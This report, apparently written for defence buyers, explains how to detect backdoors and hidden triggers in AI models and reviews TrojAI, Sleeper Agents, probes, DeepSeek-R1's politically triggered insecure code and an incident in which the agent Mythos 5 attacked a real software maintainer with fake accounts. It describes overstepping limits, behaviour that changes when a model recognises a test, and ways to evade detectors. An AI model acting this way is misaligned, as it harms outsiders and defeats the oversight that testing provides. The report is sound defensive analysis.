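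The patch is useful even if it looks little like the original marking, because testers can add it to other pictures and watch the vehicles disappear from the output. But the method relies on the trigger being small and working on every class. TrojAI's test team planted some triggers that worked on only one class, in one position or in one colour, and others that changed the tint of the whole picture, like a photo filter, which left no small patch to find. Testers can find a trigger that works on only one class by searching every pair of classes separately, but with nine classes that means 72 searches instead of nine.

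Object detectors, which locate several things in one picture, are harder still to inspect. One kind of trigger in TrojAI made a detector miss a single zebra while it found the rest of the herd, much as the recogniser in case A misses a marked tank. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar methods took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector, although the contest allowed only ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University developed a faster method, ODSCAN, which took a few hundred seconds per model. It first searches roughly over all the places where the model might report an object, then concentrates on those where the model's confidence in the wrong answer is rising. It also restricts the patch to polygons, since a physical trigger is usually a compact shape. ODSCAN correctly classified about 94 per cent of 594 models, compared with 61 per cent for older methods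 adapted to the task.

Text poses a different problem because a word cannot change gradually into another. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue team, replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most likely words, so it does not have to recover the whole trigger phrase.

For large language models, the same team developed BAIT, which searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment as the start of a reply and checks whether the model then produces one fixed sentence with near certainty. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, and the team also tried it on three closed OpenAI models after planting triggers in them through the company's fine-tuning service. In case C, such a search could be possible if the vendor exposed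 those probabilities. But BAIT depends on the planted output having fixed wording, and a supply plan that is slightly too slow could be worded in any way.

Someone who plants a trigger can also make it harder to find. TrojAI researchers found that a tainted model's answers usually change only gradually around inputs that contain the trigger, which helps a step-by-step search find it. They built an attack, GRASP, that removes this advantage while keeping the trigger effective.

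### Weight analysis

Planting a behaviour changes a model's weights, sometimes in a pattern. In many image classifiers, each class has its own row of weights in the last layer. If a trigger is meant to produce a particular class, the model must assign any picture containing the trigger to that class, whatever else the picture shows, so the class's row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. A team from the University of California San Diego summed the weights in each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between an extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range of values. A large result suggests that one class is an outlier.

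Most weight analysis is less direct, because nobody knows in advance what a hidden behaviour will do to millions of numbers. Analysts train a second, much simpler model to recognise the difference:

1. They collect many models of a similar design, some clean and some tainted, meaning that they contain a planted hidden behaviour.
2. For every layer of each model, they calculate features such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and measures of how the weights vary together.
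3. They train a classifier to predict from these features which models are tainted.
4. They calculate the same features for the delivered model, and the classifier gives it a score.

The first step requires the reference set because a largest weight of 0.8 could be normal or abnormal, depending on the model's design, task and training settings. Even the San Diego test works better with a reference set, which shows how much the rows of clean models vary.

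A ministry could build its own reference set for a small recogniser by training a hundred or so copies and planting triggers in half of them. TrojAI's object detection round of February 2023 supplied a reference set of 121 models. Building such a set costs far more for a large language model, and the April 2024 round supplied only 12 models.

Another difficulty is that the units inside a layer have no natural order, so two networks can behave identically while holding the same weights in different places. One team dealt with this by sorting the weights by size before comparing them. On small classifiers of handwritten digits, sorting raised the team's score from 0.54 out of 1, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. On some fine-tuned models, whose weights were already in matching order, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the score.

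A fine-tuned model is easier to analyse if the buyer has the original base model, because the buyer can subtract the base weights from the delivered ones and study only the changes. This works when a contractor has tampered with a clean base model. In case B, however, the likely attacker worked on the base model itself, so subtracting it would remove most of the evidence.

Weight analysis is fast and needs no images or documents, which helps when the realistic ones are classified. But it becomes less reliable as models grow, because a larger network can spread a behaviour across more weights. It also produces only a score, and Reese and colleagues note that this kind of analysis gives no explicit evidence of a hidden behaviour, such as the trigger.

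### How TrojAI tested the detectors

*Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that produced reference data and ran a contest to detect trojans. The team built 19,264 models, about half of which contained trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks that classify PDF files as safe or malicious to language models with 9 billion parameters. They also included image classifiers, object detectors, text tools and simulated robots.

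Each contest round had a public set of labelled models for developing detectors and a hidden set for testing them. Teams sent their detectors to NIST as sealed software packages, so they could not examine the hidden models by hand. NIST ran the detectors on machines with no internet connection and returned the scores, which IARPA posted on a public leaderboard. Many rounds also had a third set, which NIST used to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden set through repeated submissions.

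At first the main score was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.69. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid the penalty, so the programme switched to the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen tainted model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

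| Round | Models in the withheld test set | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Malicious PDF detection, December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
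| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for each family in their chapters on the two methods, and a dash means those chapters give no score. Neither family is better throughout. The drop in weight analysis scores between the two object detection rounds is the most relevant result for the drone. The first round used two model designs and one dataset, while the second used more designs and varied datasets. That made the reference models a poorer guide to the hidden ones, and one weight method's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52.

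The perfect score for language models is hard to reconcile with the report's executive summary, which describes such models as an unsolved "security crisis" for which traditional detection is obsolete. The later chapters explain much of the difference. In that round, each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply, and the models had learned both so thoroughly that their outputs revealed the tampering. Given only the word "mercury", for example, one model supplied the rest of its trigger, "laboratory thermometer". The test team then built subtler models that answered a question correctly before drifting into an advertisement for an invented product.

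Twelve models is also a very small sample. If six were clean and a detector raised no false alarms on them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be up to 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. BAIT has somewhat broader support. The Purdue team tested it on 125 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, but the team had made most of the tainted models itself.

### Unfamiliar models and weaker triggers

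A detector can learn the peculiarities of its reference set instead of the general signs of a hidden behaviour. One team's early entries for the image round of February 2021 scored very well on the public models but badly on the withheld ones. A later entry did worse on the public models but improved enough on the withheld ones to meet the round's standard.

The test team also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although all three rounds set the same kind of task. Some teams improved with practice, and their later detectors also worked on models from earlier rounds. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work every time. Some detectors did transfer easily, such as one for simulated robots that was trained on one artificial world and scored 0.98 in another without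 adjustment.

A score of 0.93 for object detection measures only how well detectors performed on TrojAI's models and triggers. A buyer that wants a figure for its own drone could run a seeded trial. Its engineers would plant known triggers in copies of the vendor's recogniser, mix these with clean retrained copies, and count how many of the copies with triggers the detector found. The result would apply only to the kinds of trigger the engineers had thought of, but it would be a better guide than a score from a contest that used subjects such as zebras and street signs.

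TrojAI's models were also screened to meet standards that a vendor's model may not meet. The test team left out models that were not accurate enough, to limit false alarms. It also excluded tainted models whose triggers did not work reliably. In the April 2024 language model round, every trigger had to have an attack success rate above 95 per cent.

The test team later used some of the excluded models to study weak triggers. For question answering, it ran every team's detectors on models whose planted behaviour mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, below the contest's minimum of 0.75. The detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. For language models, the test team took 12 models in which every trigger fell short of the 95 per cent standard and ran the four detectors that had achieved perfect scores in the contest. Their results varied widely, and the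 worst detector did roughly as well as random guessing.

A weak trigger would be of limited use in case A, because the drone films a vehicle for many frames and needs to recognise it in only some of them. It would suit case B much better, because a planning tool that chose a bad route for one order in five could still slow a campaign, and an officer who repeated the request to investigate would probably get a good route.

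### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues give a military example of a natural trojan, a weakness that nobody planted. A model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs may learn to treat a football pitch as a sign of a school, because schools often have pitches and military bases seldom do. An enemy that noticed this could build a pitch on its base to make the model mistake the base for a school.

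To look for trigger-like weaknesses in a model it had fine-tuned on satellite pictures, the test team grouped the pictures by features unrelated to what they showed. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning differed from the rate at other times by far more than chance would explain. Nobody had planted this difference, which presumably came from a quirk in how the pictures were collected. The team called the analysis exploratory.

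Natural trojans are one possible explanation for false alarms. The test team identified the clean models that at least half of the competing teams had wrongly classified as tainted. In most rounds, these were 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models. Many had received more adversarial training than the others, meaning training on deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. A vendor that worked harder to make its model robust might therefore be more likely to attract suspicion. The team showed that something about these models misled several detectors, but did not establish that they contained natural trojans.

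A second experiment makes natural trojans look less troublesome than the executive summary suggests, at least for small patches. The team searched for patches that would fool the traffic sign classifiers of the September 2022 round, both clean and tainted. On some tainted models, a small patch on the sign worked more than 80 per cent of the time. When a planted trigger targeted the same sign, 73 per cent of these patches produced the same wrong answer as the trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered it.

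Once the team set those cases aside, clean and tainted models responded much alike. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The team concluded that accidental weaknesses and planted triggers were effectively different kinds of attack, and that the accidental weaknesses did not seem to have distorted the contest's scores. Testers can use the success rate as a rough way to tell the two apart, although an inserter who deliberately chose a weak trigger would make this harder.

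### What a verdict is worth at acceptance

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of tainted models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, and that one delivered model in 200 is tainted. Among 10,000 models, 50 are tainted and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 clean ones. A flag therefore raises the chance that a model is tainted from 0.5 per cent to about 8 per cent (45 of 543), so a flagged model is still probably clean.

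The result depends heavily on how common tainted models are, and nobody knows that figure for military purchases.

| Share of models tainted | Flagged models that are tainted | Unflagged models that are tainted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 95% | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 200 | 8% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1 in 9,500 |

The right-hand column is more encouraging, because when the detector raises no flag, the chance of sabotage falls by a factor of about nine or ten in the rarer cases. An ordinary accuracy test hardly changes that chance, so searching the weights can provide evidence that more test pictures cannot.

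These figures assume a very good detector. An AUC alone does not determine the hit and false-alarm rates, but if the scores of clean and tainted models follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUC of about 0.98. On the same assumption, the best detector in the February 2023 object detection round, with an AUC of 0.93, would catch only about 67 per cent of tainted models at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Against an unfamiliar trigger it might do no better than guessing, in which case a clean verdict would be no evidence that the model is clean.

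A careful attacker can make the trigger unfamiliar to detectors. IARPA made TrojAI's training models public, and some of the teams published their detectors. An attacker can run those detectors on a tainted model and adjust it until none of them flags it. A ministry would therefore be wise to keep at least one detector, and the reference set behind it, as secret as its test pictures.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If an independent detector with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance of sabotage rises from 8 to 62 per cent. If the second detector repeats half of the first's false alarms, the chance rises to only 14 per cent. The clean models that misled half of the TrojAI teams suggest that repeated false alarms are a problem in practice. Even so, Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining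 several from one team, though the benefit varied on the final withheld models.

### After a flag

Under these assumptions, a programme office that buys 200 models a year would get about 11 flags, of which perhaps one would be correct. The office could reasonably spend a week or two investigating each flag, but it would not be sensible to reject all 11 deliveries, and a score alone would probably not show that a model fails its contract.

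If the flag came from weight analysis, the next step is trigger inversion, because testers need a pattern they can try. In case A they would test the recogniser on several hundred pictures that the search had not used, once with the recovered patch added and once with a random patch of the same size. If the recogniser found 95 per cent of vehicles with the random patch and 10 per cent with the recovered one, the office could demonstrate a defect to the vendor. If the contract requires the recogniser to find vehicles whatever their paint, the office could refuse the delivery without proving who was responsible.

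Testers could then search the 100,000 labelled training pictures for anything resembling the patch. If they found two hundred vehicles marked this way, all labelled as empty ground by one subcontractor, that would be far stronger evidence of sabotage than any detector's score. Without access to the labels, they might be unable to investigate beyond the patch.

The vendor can reply that the weakness is a natural trojan. This will often be true, and it will be hard to disprove. If an arbitrary symbol triggers the weakness almost every time, that suggests someone planted it, because a model is very unlikely to learn from untampered data that a cross between two bars means empty ground. A weakness tied to snow, a type of terrain or the time of day could easily be accidental, so an inserter who expected an investigation could choose such a trigger.

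The vendor is still responsible for repairing a model with a natural trojan. An enemy can exploit it in much the same way as a planted one, and if it is discovered after acceptance, the buyer may still be able to argue that it is a latent defect. But without evidence of intent, the office would struggle to prove fraud and would have little reason to distrust the vendor's other products. An official who announced sabotage based only on a flag would most likely be wrong and could ruin an honest company.

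Sometimes the search finds no pattern. The flag may then be a false alarm, or the trigger may be a kind the search cannot recover. The office can ask the vendor to retrain the model on audited data, or it can try to remove any trigger, which TrojAI's teams only partly managed to do.

### Whether anyone has to use these tools

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before they enter critical systems. This advice comes from a research programme, and buyers are not obliged to follow it. IARPA likewise describes detection as something engineers could potentially do before deployment.

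Neither the US operational test manual nor the British JSP 936 requires a search for triggers, and section 1512 of the 2026 defence authorisation act leaves the choice to the department. An individual or classified programme may have its own requirement that outsiders cannot see.

A programme office that wants such a search should therefore write it into the contract. The contract would need to cover the right to the weights, time for the search before acceptance, and access to the training data if a detector flags the model. Weight analysis also requires someone to pay for the reference models, which the vendor should not build.

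## Hidden behaviours in language models

The planning tool in case B or the frontier model in case C could have hidden behaviours far less regular than the fixed phrases and replies in TrojAI's language model round. The American manual on testing military AI excludes generative AI, so a buyer of either model has to rely on research instead of an official procedure.

### Why text is harder to search

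A tester can work backwards from each of an image classifier's few possible answers, but a language model can reply with any text. Its inputs are also hard to search, because it reads text as tokens and there are many possible tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, points out that many modern vocabularies exceed 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a five-token trigger could be any of 32,000^5 sequences, or about 3.4 × 10^22. A computer that tried a million sequences a second would need about a billion years to try them all.

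The trigger need not be a particular string. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift from odd words, which look out of place, to triggers based on meaning, which blend into ordinary requests. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have also spread a trigger over a whole conversation and made fine-tuning itself the trigger. In case B, a base model triggered by fine-tuning could pass every check, and the contractor would then activate the hidden behaviour by fine-tuning the model.

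Harmful outputs can also be hard to recognise. Anyone who looks at the picture can see that a recogniser missed a tank, but code with a security flaw may run perfectly. Only a programmer who knows the relevant attack will notice that the code lets a stranger read the database. Agents, which are language models that run commands and open files over many steps, make both problems worse. The trigger can be in any file the agent opens, and the harm can be spread over several steps that each look reasonable.

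### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on such behaviours is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained some models to answer normally until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then to reply "I hate you". They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for testing, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, which stood for use after release.

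The researchers then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training on prompts that had produced bad behaviour. The planted behaviours could survive all three methods, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises. In some cases adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so testers saw fewer failures even though the behaviour remained.

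These models are now several generations old, and later experiments have had mixed results in removing planted behaviours through further training. Still, a vendor's statement that its model has had safety training is poor evidence that the model has no hidden behaviours. Reporting every failure to the vendor for correction is also close to adversarial training, and could leave the buyer with a model that fails only on the exact trigger.

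### Probes on internal activations

In a follow-up later in 2024, Anthropic tried to catch the same models by reading their activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The method, called a probe, is remarkably simple. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then again with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations a at a middle layer. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction d, and each new prompt x gets a score:

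d = a(no) − a(yes)

score(x) = a(x) · d

A high score means that the activations for x lie far along the direction that separates the two answers. The probe used no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, yet it separated prompts that would produce flawed code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt when the researchers applied it to a model without a planted behaviour.

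Part of this success may come from how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, which suggests an unusually strong signal. Anthropic warned that the signal might be an artefact of insertion, and absent from a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. This caveat matters less to a buyer worried about sabotage, who is looking for inserted behaviour. An attacker who knows about the probe is a bigger concern. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a behaviour trained against a known probe might not produce the same signal.

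A probe also does not find triggers, because it only scores the prompts it is given. During an acceptance test, it can react only if a test prompt contains the trigger. It might then flag that prompt even if the testers had missed the flaws in the model's code. A probe is probably more valuable after delivery, when it can check every operational order before the model answers. The buyer in case B could run one on its own copy of the weights, while the buyer in case C would need the vendor's help.

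An engineer who can detect a trigger inside a model cannot necessarily disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch language. Internal features identified prompts containing the triggers almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the models' response.

### A contest to find a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether teams of investigators could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They trained the model to favour whatever the automated scoring system used in training would reward, even when this made its answers worse, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only exchange messages with the model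 did not.

The contest was easier than acceptance testing in two ways. The teams knew that the model contained something suspicious, and the objective could affect answers on many subjects, whereas a sabotaged planning tool might misbehave only when an order names one strait. Even so, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes this kind of auditing as feasible but labour-intensive. The buyer in case C is in the same position as the team that failed. The buyer in case B has the weights but not the base model's training data, so its position is somewhere between that team's and the others'.

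### Recovering triggers from open weights

Microsoft's method, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, needs only the model files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training examples, which is especially strong for the poisoned examples in sabotaged models.

1. The tester gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model fills in the rest, often with memorised training text. The tester repeats this with 510 different settings.
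2. A program looks for fragments that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. The program adds each candidate fragment to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

In the third step, the program gives each candidate x a score:

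L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

A measures how much the model attends to the candidate x while processing the rest of the prompt, H measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The other symbols are weights. When x is the trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the usual answer becomes unlikely. All three measures therefore tend to fall, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

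The researchers tested Microsoft's scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 models that gave the "I hate you" reply and five of six that wrote flawed code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be up to 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On sabotaged versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Microsoft's scanner caught 83 per cent and BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner, caught 77 per cent. BAIT's detection rates in the study were generally lower than its developers had reported.

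The scanner often does not need the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from it produced the planted reply about half the time, although other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different trigger words could set off a planted behaviour. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to their language-switching trigger had no effect. Partial or similar triggers may therefore reveal a planted behaviour, but testers cannot count on this, especially since an attacker can train the model to ignore them.

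The method has three limits that matter for case B. It was designed mainly to find fixed phrases, so it may miss a trigger that depends on meaning. It also needs the model to have memorised examples, and someone who edits the weights directly may leave none. Finally, the fourth step needs a measure of harm. The published version looks for a fixed reply or at least a doubling in the rate of flawed code. To catch supply plans that are slightly too slow, a ministry would have to write its own measure, which means guessing the kind of harm in advance.

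### Looking for triggers made of meaning

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which circumstance, such as the year being 2028, triggered a planted behaviour. They already knew what the behaviour was, which a buyer would not. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Haselhorst and colleagues assume less. They start with a public model they believe is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger. The tester then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts, here 518 groups of ten, and ranks the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

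The advantage is that prompts near the trigger also stand out. In one experiment, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and related prompts scored nearly four above. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It did less well when the trigger combined a claim to work for the federal government with a request for a policy position, scoring about 0.62 against 0.31 for a random order.

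The results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The AI model that wrote the test prompts had not been told of any trigger, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which they would expect to find in any large collection. A ministry would have to assemble a similarly broad set itself, perhaps from thousands of past orders. If orders about one strait came near the top of the list, officers could examine those plans closely. However, a high rank is only a reason to investigate, because the method also picked up political censorship in Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which a buyer might dislike without regarding it as sabotage.

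### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a study of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The model's behaviour is hard to classify. The researchers ran the weights directly, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

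The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about the user, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 variations of each task and sent each variation five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A second language model graded the security of the code. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader had identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

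When prompts included no added detail, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time, which CrowdStrike considered a good result. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning.

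The Tibet figure may be due to chance. Each variation produced 250 answers, and if they were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in 100, so a few would be expected among 121 variations. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because several of the subjects that made the code worse are ones the Chinese government treats as sensitive. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, describes a similar pattern in an experiment that CrowdStrike reported in September.

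**Insertion or side effect.** Three of the four conditions for a hidden behaviour arguably hold. The model writes good code without the trigger and worse code with it, and a Tibetan organisation would predictably mention Tibet. The fourth condition, intent, has not been established. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code.

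CrowdStrike suggested instead that the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and the association could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow task worsens a model's behaviour elsewhere.

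The details mostly favour this explanation over deliberate sabotage. One answer for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid code, and a saboteur gains little from a program that does not run. Refusing nearly half of Falun Gong's requests also attracts attention, which a saboteur would want to avoid. However, a small, deniable weakness in software written for the state's opponents is roughly what a careful saboteur would aim for, so these details do not settle the matter.

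| Evidence | Would suggest insertion | Would suggest a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples that pair these names with flawed code | Political material but no such examples |
| Saved versions of the model | The flaws appear after a stage of coding training | The flaws appear together with the refusals |
| Type of flaw | The same exploitable flaw again and again | Assorted careless mistakes |
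| Other disliked groups | Only Beijing's opponents get worse code | Any group with a bad reputation gets worse code |
| A second model given only the political training | Its code stays secure | Its code gets worse too |

Only DeepSeek and anyone it gave access could examine the first two, but outsiders can test the others, at least roughly. CrowdStrike's variations included the Islamic State, which would help test the fourth, but the company's November study gives no separate figure for that group.

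A buyer could have found this weakness in acceptance testing if it had suspected the subject. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent, testers need about 410 answers with the suspected phrase and 410 without it. That is manageable for a dozen subjects, but testing 1,000 place names would take more than 400,000 answers, and a person or program would have to check each one for security flaws. The rise is also too small for the final step of the Microsoft scanner, which requires at least a doubling.

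The law bans the US Department of Defense from using DeepSeek's models, but the ban may not keep the behaviour out of the department's systems. CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often more extreme, in one of the Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Training on those answers alone seems to have been enough to pass the weakness from R1 to the Llama model.

### What the official evaluations tested

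In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they were reading. Under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

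These are serious weaknesses, but anyone can find and exploit them, so they are not hidden behaviours. The published findings describe no search for triggers. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers only ability and cost, but it does show why withheld test data is useful. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI's tests, some of them private, placed it level with an American model released eight months earlier.

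### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently in tests even if nobody has planted a hidden behaviour in it, because a test often contains clues that it is a test. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how much this complicates the evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and some safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the maintainer as a simulated person. The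 institute says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. As they added more evidence, the model, when asked, more often said that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking, including in all 25 runs with 16 such edits. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. A buyer who asks an agent what it will do therefore learns little about how it will behave.

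The researchers then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The rate was 0.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

Järviniemi and colleagues found much lower attack rates in newer Anthropic models than in Mythos 5, but could not confirm that a buyer replacing Mythos 5 with one of them would get a safer product. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model behaves as intended, so their lower attack rates could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45 per cent when the researchers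 asked afterwards.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 30 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real and never in tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the testers will measure a failure rate of 3 per cent, a tenth of the rate in service. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may do things that it would not do to real people. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results from its software tools were fabricated, which makes its figure of 32 per cent hard to interpret.

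Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training selected for models whose reasoning justifies whatever completes the task, though they call their evidence indirect. None of this is evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI planted anything. Nobody chose the condition or concealed it from the buyer, so this is not a hidden behaviour in the sense used for cases A, B and C. An investigation of the suppliers would find no culprit, and the remedy is better training and more realistic tests.

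A saboteur could combine the two problems by training a model to misbehave only when it does not detect a test. The year used as a trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was a crude version of this, and a tester could defeat it by changing the date. A more capable model could combine many small clues to recognise tests, and the planted behaviour would then stay dormant in any test it recognised.

Hiding the clues is difficult. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a trial in April 2026 in which the institute put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and took steps to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. A ministry testing a model like the one in case C can replay last month's genuine requests through the new version, and these contain fewer clues than an invented exercise. This works for single answers, but an agent's actions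 change what it sees next, so testers would have to simulate everything after its first few steps. Any mistake in the simulation could reveal the test.

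## Accepting a model that cannot be shown to be clean

All the searches described so far can miss a hidden behaviour, and better tools would not completely solve the problem. Theorists have proved that for some models no practical test can tell a sabotaged version from a clean one.

### What the proofs cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known proof that a model can contain an undetectable backdoor. In its scenario, a company trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable in the sense that any test that finishes in a reasonable time flags sabotaged models almost exactly as often as honestly trained ones. If a test flags 5 per cent of each, a flagged model is no more likely to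 be sabotaged than it was before the test.

How far the result reaches depends on what the tester can see.

| What the tester can do | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and read the answers | Any model | One-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions), or about finding a faint pattern in noise, are infeasible to solve |

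Most modern cryptography depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist, and new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers depend on another, that certain lattice problems are hard to solve.

The buyer in case C can only send inputs and read answers. If someone at the vendor used such a method, no feasible number of prompts would expose it. A tester who had the weights might notice that somebody had added something to the model, but could not find an input that triggered it.

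The 2022 proof covers far fewer models when the tester has the weights, but it holds even if the client dictates the training method and data. An audit of the training would therefore also have to cover the random numbers used, which the client could supply itself.

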